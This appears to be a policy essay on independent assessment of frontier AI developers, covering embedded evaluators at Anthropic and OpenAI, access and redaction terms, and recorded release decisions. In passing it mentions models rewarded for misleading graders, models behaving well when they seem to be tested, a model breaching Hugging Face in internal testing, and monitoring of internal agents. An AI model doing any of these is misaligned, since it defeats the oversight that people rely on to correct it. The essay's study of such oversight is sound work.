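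Assessors can also measure how good their tests are. They could secretly train a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill into some models and see how often the testers find it. If the testers find it in 14 of 20 models, the detection rate is probably between 48% and 85%, which narrows the chance that a model has a dangerous skill despite passing to between about 2% and 6%. The planted skills might be easier to find than natural ones, so the true range is wider. Repeating the exercise each year would still show whether the tests were improving.

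The objection is strong against the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model is released, because approval is a yes or a no however uncertain the evidence is. It is much weaker against a body that publishes estimates and leaves the decision to someone else. An AI assessor could also try out its tests before any decision depended on them, as American nuclear regulators did with their safety goals.

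Hassabis's plan could include such a trial, since reviews would begin as voluntary and become compulsory once the process has been shown to work. The plan needs to define what counts as proof, so that the companies cannot keep postponing the compulsory stage. A government could set that standard now, for instance that the testers must find at least 18 of 20 planted skills in two successive years.

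## Getting access to developers without losing independence

Most of the evidence about how dangerous a frontier model is belongs to the company that built it. This includes the training records, the unreleased versions and the logs of what the model did on the company's own servers. The company also employs the engineers who can explain this evidence. An assessor needs the company's permission to examine the evidence or talk to the engineers, so it depends on the company it is judging.

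In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to account publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the evidence behind them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets outside evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic thinks these evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But people who work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers do depend on it operationally. An access agreement can reduce that dependence but not remove it.

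### What tests from outside miss

Outside evaluators have mostly tested saved versions of a model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive replies. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model will answer dangerous biology questions, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that it leaves out risks that depend on how developers train, use and supervise their models.

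An evaluator with only API access sees only how the model responds to the evaluator. During training, the model may have earned rewards for misleading the software that graded it. If it also learned to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, more tests of the same kind will not help much, but the evaluator might find direct evidence of the cheating in the training records.

An evaluator also can't learn from the API how the developer uses the model internally. Developers let their most capable models write code and run experiments, often long before release. The danger depends on what the model has permission to do, whether a monitor watches it, and whether anyone reads the monitor's alerts. The same model could be fairly safe at one company and dangerous at another. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during internal testing, so an evaluation in the week before release would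 have come too late.

Some important questions, such as how much AI is speeding up a developer's research, are about the company rather than any one model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that anyone who looks only at Anthropic's released models can argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Data on unreleased models, which only Anthropic has, make that argument much harder to defend.

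### What an access agreement has to settle

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, identify seven questions that the two sides have to answer before an embedded assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, covers many of the same issues.

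| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | The Forum's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| What may assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions, and the models' alignment | Models, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguards |
| What information do they get? | Whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, unless it gives a specific reason to refuse | The same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff doing comparable work, plus private conversations with employees |
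| How long do they stay? | Continuously | No condition |
| When do they assess? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | No condition |
| What protects each side? | Terms agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on findings, and protection from retaliation |
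| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process |
| Whom do they tell about a serious problem? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government | The board and other oversight bodies, promptly and without a filter |

The two documents agree on most points, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Markus Anderljung, one of GovAI's authors, also signed the Forum's letter, as did several people who run or work for evaluation organisations. These evaluators know the work well, but they would also benefit if every developer had to host them.

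Giving assessors the same access as the company's own risk team is a good rule because nobody has to list every relevant database in advance. But if the company keeps its risk team from seeing something, such as its plans for the next training run, the assessors will not see it either. They should therefore be able to ask for more access than the risk team has, and get a written reason for any refusal.

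Decisions about scope and duration affect each other. A fixed three-week visit on one subject suits a company that wants to prepare for it, and the assessors' time may be up when they notice something odd outside that subject. Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic visits may have to do for now, but they don't regard them as equal to a permanent team.

Security terms protect both the developer and the assessor's reputation. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets will attract more attacks, which is a good reason to let assessors read the most sensitive material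 on the developer's own machines and take very little away. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting assessors and making them wait before joining a competitor.

The weakest part of both documents is what they allow a developer to redact. The Forum would limit redaction to "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but a frontier developer could describe most of what it knows about training models as critical intellectual property. The time limit applies to the process of redacting, but an agreement could also make the redactions themselves expire, for instance after 18 months, when competitors will probably have worked out many of the same methods.

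### Earlier visits and reviews

Until autumn 2026, assessors had worked inside developers only in small numbers and for short periods. They had also reviewed documents and models from outside, on varying terms.

| Period | Scale | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models | METR saw the drafts with and without redactions |
| February to March 2026 | METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month | Each gave access to its most capable internal models |
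| March 2026 | One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic | Covered some of its internal monitoring and security systems |
| July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI | They could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident or directly access the relevant infrastructure data |
| Published October 2026 | One METR and one Redwood employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's internal monitoring | Covered the monitoring system only |
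| Published October 2026 | METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report | METR saw only the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review |

The scale comes mainly from Charnock and colleagues and from METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work. The investigation at OpenAI had too few people for the amount of material, so the investigators had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

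Anthropic did not use its veto over the October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company redacted nothing and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during its review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four developers, notes that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it explicitly says otherwise.

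### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to permanently hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements.

| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
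| Access | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with company computers and desks | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Scope | Broad: safety practices and commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and training | A separate subject for each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo's pilot |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish |
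| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive material | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, including evidence |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic made the commitment by itself and can end it | Apollo's pilot ends unless the two sides extend it |

春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR staff have employee-level internal access at Anthropic. News coverage focused on the company's promise not to block their reports, as in Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentioned in its first sentence that Anthropic could still require redactions, which proved to be the more important term. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

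OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI, and will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
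4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions.) The first phase covers only this run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

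Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He also thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise, and the wording supports him, since "some of the same internal resources" is less than an employee has. But OpenAI's narrower approach has the advantage that readers will be able to see whether Apollo confirmed, rejected or could not assess each of the four claims. A general mandate to examine safety practices gives an assessor more freedom, but makes it harder for outsiders to see which practices the assessor did not examine.

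Apollo's publishing principles are close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Apollo will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

The terms on conversations with staff are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it. The rule is understandable, because engineers misremember things and a casual remark can be wrong. But it gives the company a second filter on the information that an embedded assessor is best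 placed to hear. However, if OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, fits the description of an independent assessor least well. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such work is useful, but the Forum's letter rules out assessors with other significant commercial business with the developer. Goodfire's work probably should not count toward the independent scrutiny OpenAI has accepted.

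### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the fullest embedded assessment so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could move from one level of danger to the next faster than its safeguards or regulators can adapt.

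METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort was equal to about two and a half full-time staff, or some 27 person-weeks. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free tokens (the units by which AI companies charge for using their models), which it used mostly to analyse data.

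For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that this number has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Given this uncertainty, METR concludes only that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and says it would not be surprised if the true figure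 were nearer 1.3 or 3.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for a factor of about 1.7. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, AI's part would be about 1.2 to 2.6.

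Those figures bear on a disagreement about wording. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

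METR was right about this. Anthropic's public sentence fairly summarized its best guess, but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Nobody outside the company could have corrected this without access to the private version. The correction required no new experiment, and it is one of the clearest benefits of embedded assessment so far.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold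 for dramatic acceleration.

### What the redactions leave

Anthropic left METR's main conclusions about risk intact but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. According to METR, the company said the redactions protect confidential details that would help competitors advance faster.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any finding depended significantly on it. Its report opens with a statement about the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove. It also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

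Readers can rely on the claim about pace more than on the other conclusions, because METR published its estimate on the index, the interval and the effect of using other methods. Without seeing any secret documents, a sceptic can object that Anthropic built the index, that benchmarks reward tasks with clear answers, or that 1.4 is a better figure than 1.9. It would be reasonable to accept that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but to treat "twice as fast" as a rough figure.

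The 80% figure is much weaker. METR calls it a substantially uncertain judgement, and readers can't see most of what it is based on. It deserves about as much weight as the opinion of well-informed people who spent eleven weeks on the question and admit they are partly guessing.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most important finding for policymakers, but it is also the hardest to check. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders would have trouble finding the mistake if METR had overlooked one. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of the new arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis without seeing the evidence behind it.

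Redaction would do more damage if the assessor had to base its conclusions only on the evidence left after the developer's cuts, because the developer could then control the result by removing alarming evidence. METR's terms mostly prevent this, because METR formed its view on everything it saw and published that view unredacted. An assessor may still leave out a passage that it expects the company to cut, and no count of redactions would include that omission.

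Anthropic's stated reason deserves to be taken seriously. If the evidence shows how the company trains models faster, publishing it could speed up every other developer and increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. The reason is also commercially convenient, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular cut for safety or for commercial advantage, but the assessor can. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. Every access agreement should give the assessor the right to judge cuts to its own reports in the same way.

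Cotra (2026) had set a higher standard in September, arguing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Publishing it would let developers copy each other's safety practices, scientists outside the industry join the debate, and everyone judge whether the evaluators were any good. She accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but does not want them to have to rely on evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. She thought a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident would reach an interpretation about as good as her own.

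The November report does not meet that standard, and probably could not have met it in full. Cotra's first reason applies well to safety practices, which everyone should want competitors to copy, but not to methods of speeding up research, which are dangerous for competitors to copy. Her third reason still applies. If readers can't see the evidence, they can't tell careful evaluators from careless or overfriendly ones, and a developer could eventually choose a careless or overfriendly one.

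The formal terms are also a poor guide to how much readers will see. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the October review, but it redacted nothing. It could only redact the November report, yet it removed most of the best evidence. The main difference was that METR had based the October review on a single document, while the November team had looked at unreleased models and how Anthropic trains them. When assessors get more access to a developer's core work, more of what they learn is likely to be secret, so their judgement improves faster than the public's ability to check it.

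One remedy is to let more people read the full version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see it, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator who didn't work on the first report could also study the same evidence. The Forum wants developers to host several organisations and let them reveal where their conclusions differ. If two teams read the redacted material and reach the same view about bottlenecks, readers have much more reason to believe it when the teams have different backgrounds, and agreement would add less if they share friends, funders and assumptions.

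### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by pointing to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The two roles are similar day to day, since both kinds of assessor work in the organisation's offices, learn how it operates, and can notice problems that never appear in formal documents.

METR has none of the legal powers over Anthropic that American bank examiners and regulators have over banks. Charnock and colleagues cite the American statute on examining national banks as a precedent for on-site assessment. Under that law, examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiner, redact the examiner's report or make the examiner leave. If the examiner finds something seriously wrong, the regulator can fine the bank, restrict its business or order it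 to fix the problem.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison with bank examiners is so misleading that it amounts to sabotaging real oversight. He exaggerates when he writes that bank regulators send people to prison, since that takes prosecutors and a court, and he offers no evidence that Amodei meant to deceive anyone. But he is right about the central point, which is that banks are required to accept their examiners, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it.

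METR has an advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings. Examiners' reports are confidential, which works tolerably well because examiners report to an authority that can act. METR has no such authority behind it, so its influence comes almost entirely from telling the public what it found. A redaction therefore weakens METR more than it would weaken an examiner. When Anthropic removes evidence from METR's report, there may be no regulator who has read the original.

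A contract can give an AI assessor some of what a bank examiner has, including interviews without a manager present, written reasons when the company withholds something, and direct access to the board. Only a law can give the assessor the power to compel an unwilling company. Even with such powers, examiners who work inside a bank for years may come to see things as the bank does or hope for a job there. Congress makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. Embedded AI assessors need a similar rule at least as much, because so few other employers need their skills.

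### METR's closeness, size and dependence on goodwill

Gyges makes several complaints about METR itself, some stronger than others. The first is about its social ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

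He also questions METR's finances. The free tokens are worth a great deal, even if METR only uses them for research. He traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, though he admits he can't prove that anyone intended the money for METR. However, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could pay its staff for some time without any one developer's help. It could manage without the free tokens, but it couldn't continue the work without access.

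METR's published criticism of Anthropic is the best reply to the charge that the two are too close. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence did not adequately support it. It criticised a staff survey for being too small and poorly worded, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November it contradicted the company's public wording on acceleration, suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed one of its thresholds, and said at the top of its report that most of the best evidence was missing.

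This is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but it tells us less about what would happen if a lot of money depended on the finding. Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. The finding on acceleration was also less unwelcome to Anthropic than it looks, because Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. METR and Anthropic's leaders share many beliefs about where AI is heading, and even an honest assessor can fail to question an assumption that all its friends hold. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that the data changed their minds on this question. Assessors from a different background would still be a useful check on other questions.

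Gyges's objection about size is stronger. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment showed that a few people can investigate one well-chosen question, but they can't watch a whole company. METR is also now working inside OpenAI. If five developers each hosted six METR staff, only about five people would be left to run METR's other evaluations. The new funding will help METR hire, but the scarcity of experts limits how quickly it can grow. For the next year or two, developers and METR will have to choose a few questions to study, and METR should choose at least some of them itself.

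Anthropic's ability to remove METR is the most serious weakness, since METR can't fix it through good conduct. Ending the arrangement would hurt Anthropic's reputation, because it publicly promised continuing access and journalists would ask why it had stopped. But the harm would be smaller if the company acted quietly, for example by delaying access to a new system or letting an agreement lapse during a reorganisation. METR would also have to consider how its other hosts would view an assessor that had fallen out with a developer.

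The parties could reduce this threat without waiting for legislation. An agreement could require six months' notice of termination, with full access until the last day, and let the assessor publish a final report on why the arrangement ended. The developer would then gain little by removing an assessor just before an unwelcome finding, because the assessor would still have time to finish the work. Neither the Forum's conditions nor the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues include such a notice period, although the Forum asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that would survive it. A developer confident in its own conduct should find the clause easy to accept.

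## Turning findings into a recorded decision

Assessors with good access still have to pass their findings on to someone who can act on them. A written record of that handover lets outsiders see who estimated the risk, who accepted it and why.

### The handover in six steps

1. Before testing starts, the decider writes down the question, the thresholds and the options, such as releasing the model to everyone, releasing it only to vetted organisations, or waiting.
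2. The assessors write down their findings, how confident they are in each, where they disagree with one another, and what they did not test. They sign and date this part before the decider writes anything.
3. The developer's engineers get a few days to propose factual corrections in writing. The assessors decide whether to accept them.
4. The decider writes a separate part giving the acceptable level of risk, the benefits that count in favour of release, and the reasons for the decision. This part answers every finding, even if the answer is that the decider will do nothing about it.
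5. The developer publishes both parts on the day of release, with whatever redactions the access agreement allows.
6. An assessor who thinks the decider has misread or ignored a finding can take it to the board or a public authority, which has to reply by a fixed date.

The order of steps 2 and 4 matters most. If assessors write after they know the decision, they will feel pressure to support it.

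Assessors often leave out details that readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked, so a common form would probably improve all three. The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good example to follow. It breaks the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one without reconstructing the whole argument. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

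### A record for an invented model

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Heron 4. Before testing, the company decided it would offer the public a version without biology safeguards only if a trial with novices doing a harmless stand-in task ruled out an uplift of more than 10 percentage points.

The assessors sign Part A on 3 March.

| Part A | The assessors' findings |
|---|---|
| Finding 1 | With Heron 4 and no safeguards, 24 of 200 novices succeeded (12%), compared with 13 of 200 without the model (6.5%). The uplift is 5.5 points (95% interval −0.2 to +11.2). |
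| Finding 2 | In 300 hours, skilled testers found two ways round the safeguards. Engineers have closed one. The other still works and takes about 20 hours to set up. |
| Confidence | High that the uplift in this trial's conditions is below 15 points. Moderate that there is no easier way round the safeguards. |
| Disagreement | One of the five assessors thinks novices with more practice would have done much better with the model. |
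| Not tested | Trained biologists, attackers who combine several models, and requests in languages other than English. |

The chief executive signs Part B on 6 March.

| Part B | The company's decision |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | An uplift above 10 points is unacceptable for a public model. The trial did not rule that out. |
| Decision | Release Heron 4 to the public with safeguards on 16 March. Offer the version without them only to vetted laboratories. |
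| Benefits weighed | Hospital staff in a pilot finished their paperwork a third faster. Waiting a month would delay this benefit but not lose it. |
| Answer to finding 1 | The safeguards stay on for the public. |
| Answer to finding 2 | The company accepts the remaining weakness for up to 30 days, because its monitoring should catch an account that spends 20 hours on an attack. |
| What would change the decision | Someone finds a way round the safeguards that takes less than five hours, or the company confirms an attempt to misuse the model for a weapon. |
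| Unresolved concern | The assessors doubt that monitoring would catch an attacker who uses several accounts. The board's safety committee must reply by 13 March. |

Critics can now dispute the limit and the trial separately, by arguing that 10 points is too generous or that 400 novices are too few.

The record also shows a weakness in the company's reasoning. The company's claim that "monitoring should catch" an attacker is an estimate of risk, but it appears in Part B, where no assessor has tested it. The board should ask for a test of the monitoring before replying.

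### Why "safe" and "below threshold" are mixed verdicts

Neither part of the record describes Heron 4 as safe, because calling a model safe means both estimating its risk and accepting that risk. Two people can agree that Heron 4 adds 5.5 points and still disagree about whether it is safe.

"Below threshold" is sometimes a technical finding. If the decider has published a limit of 10 points and named the statistic to compare with it, an assessor can report the result without judging how much risk is acceptable. The assessor cannot avoid that judgement when the threshold is a phrase such as "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

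Anthropic added protective measures to Mythos 5 despite placing it below CB-2. In response, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. This would make the extra safeguards more predictable, but someone would have to interpret each new level too.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process that also separates the verdict from the decision. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That judgement depends partly on how the developer will deploy the model and on the wider risk landscape.

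### Should assessors recommend an action?

At OpenAI, internal advisers called the Safety Advisory Group recommend specific safeguards. The company's leadership can reject the group's view, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

There is a good case for having assessors recommend a decision as well as report their findings. The people who tested the safeguards know best which ones are likely to hold, and a busy executive may not see what the results imply. A recommendation also makes it obvious when the executive has overridden the assessors, whereas an executive who receives only findings can ignore them without saying so.

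The case against letting assessors recommend a release is that they would have to decide how much risk the benefits are worth, usually with little evidence about the benefits and no authority to make that decision. They may also soften a recommendation that they expect the decision-maker to reject, as Southwood's committee did when it didn't recommend removing cattle brains from British food. And an executive who likes the recommendation can deflect criticism by saying that the experts approved the release.

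Conditional advice avoids most of these problems. Heron 4's assessors could write that if the company wants to be confident of keeping the uplift below 10 points, it should leave the safeguards on. They could write similar advice for each option, and the company would still have to choose. An internal team can reasonably recommend one option in a separate signed note, because the company's leaders need practical advice. An outside body should normally stop at conditional advice, because the public relies on it for an estimate that does not depend on how much risk anyone is willing to accept.

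In an emergency, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, assessors should be able to call for an immediate halt under rules the decider agreed to beforehand.

### Mythos 5.2, from evidence to release

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of the CB-2 threshold. That judgement combined a finding about the model with a choice about where to set the threshold, which was the ability to replace the scarce experts who could develop a new weapon. Anthropic had updated the threshold by August, so a record of the November decision should identify the version it used.

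The September tests of Mythos 5.1, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), show how much this definition leaves open to interpretation. Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without specialists beat one specialist team on every measure.

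That looks like evidence that the model can replace a specialist. Anthropic gave more weight to other evidence, including the model's weak original ideas and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. None of the experts who tried to plan an attack with the model rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. These are reasonable grounds for the verdict, but another assessor could have interpreted the same results differently.

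For Mythos 5.2, the evidence was again mixed. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 days without the model. If the teams used all 16 hours, or about two working days, the model made them about seven and a half times as fast by that estimate. But the feasibility scores were low. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, teams also had operational problems that came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model's abilities. Better tools could remove some of those problems without a new model.

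| Step in the Mythos 5.2 decision | Finding or choice |
|---|---|
| CB-2 means replacing a world-leading specialist | Choice |
| Anthropic tests 32 people on two scenarios, with 16 hours for the task | Choice of method |
| 27 of the 32 say they could not have finished in time without the model | Finding about what participants believed |
| Graders estimate 15 days of work without the model, and rate no plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Finding that relies on expert opinion |
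| The model's weaknesses matter more than the time it saves | Interpretation, including a choice about the burden of proof |
| Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2 | Mixed verdict |
| The public gets Fable with safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos | Choice |

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict because the improvement was modest and seemed unlikely to have pushed the model past the threshold. He expects somebody will eventually find a way to overcome the models' weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in what people can do with them. He is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch that jump in advance.

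His agreement therefore supports the tests less than it seems to, because it relies heavily on the new model being only a small step from the previous one. That reasoning gets weaker each time a company repeats it. If each of ten modest upgrades has a 4% chance of crossing the line, an assessor who always answers "probably not this one" will usually be right, but there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the ten crosses it.

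Better tests would help more than reinterpreting the same results. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups, run larger human trials and commission independent assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was from May.

The final choice also needed evidence about benefits. In its launch post, Anthropic reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A decider also needs to know how much of the benefit would remain if only vetted organisations had the model. Physicists and mathematicians would lose a great deal under that option, and they don't need help with virology. That is a good argument for what Anthropic did, and in a written record the company would have to make the argument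 itself.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

Developers have begun to require more documentation before a decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risk, like those that nuclear and aviation companies write. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

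In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages in a model's life: research, use by staff and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

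| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's best models try to break the isolation, and keep trying throughout this stage |
| Use by staff | The internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | Tests of the model's alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it |
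| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse | Further safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of warnings from staff use |

The middle stage can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a few staff used a model trained for very long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The finding clearly changed a decision, although the model already had access to real systems when the failures occurred.

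One weakness of the reviews is who checks them. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group is allowed, but not required, to examine the decision at each stage. The group also settles disputes about whether to disclose an incident, so it could have to decide whether to tell the public about a failure in a model whose safeguards it had recommended. The board committee, or someone else outside the group, would be a better judge of that.

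Safety cases carry a different danger, because the author sets out to show that something is acceptably safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and so missed the hazard. A developer could make the same mistake with a model that closely resembles its predecessors. One remedy is to have someone outside the project write the strongest case against proceeding, and to require executives to answer it in Part B.

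Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee, testified at trial that the committee had formally requested delays to model releases twice (quoted by Not For Private Gain, 2026, a campaign about the company's restructuring). Many other times, the committee asked for more information before its final review. This is encouraging evidence that oversight inside a company can affect a release. But the public learned of these requests from a lawsuit, when they should have been in the record of each release.

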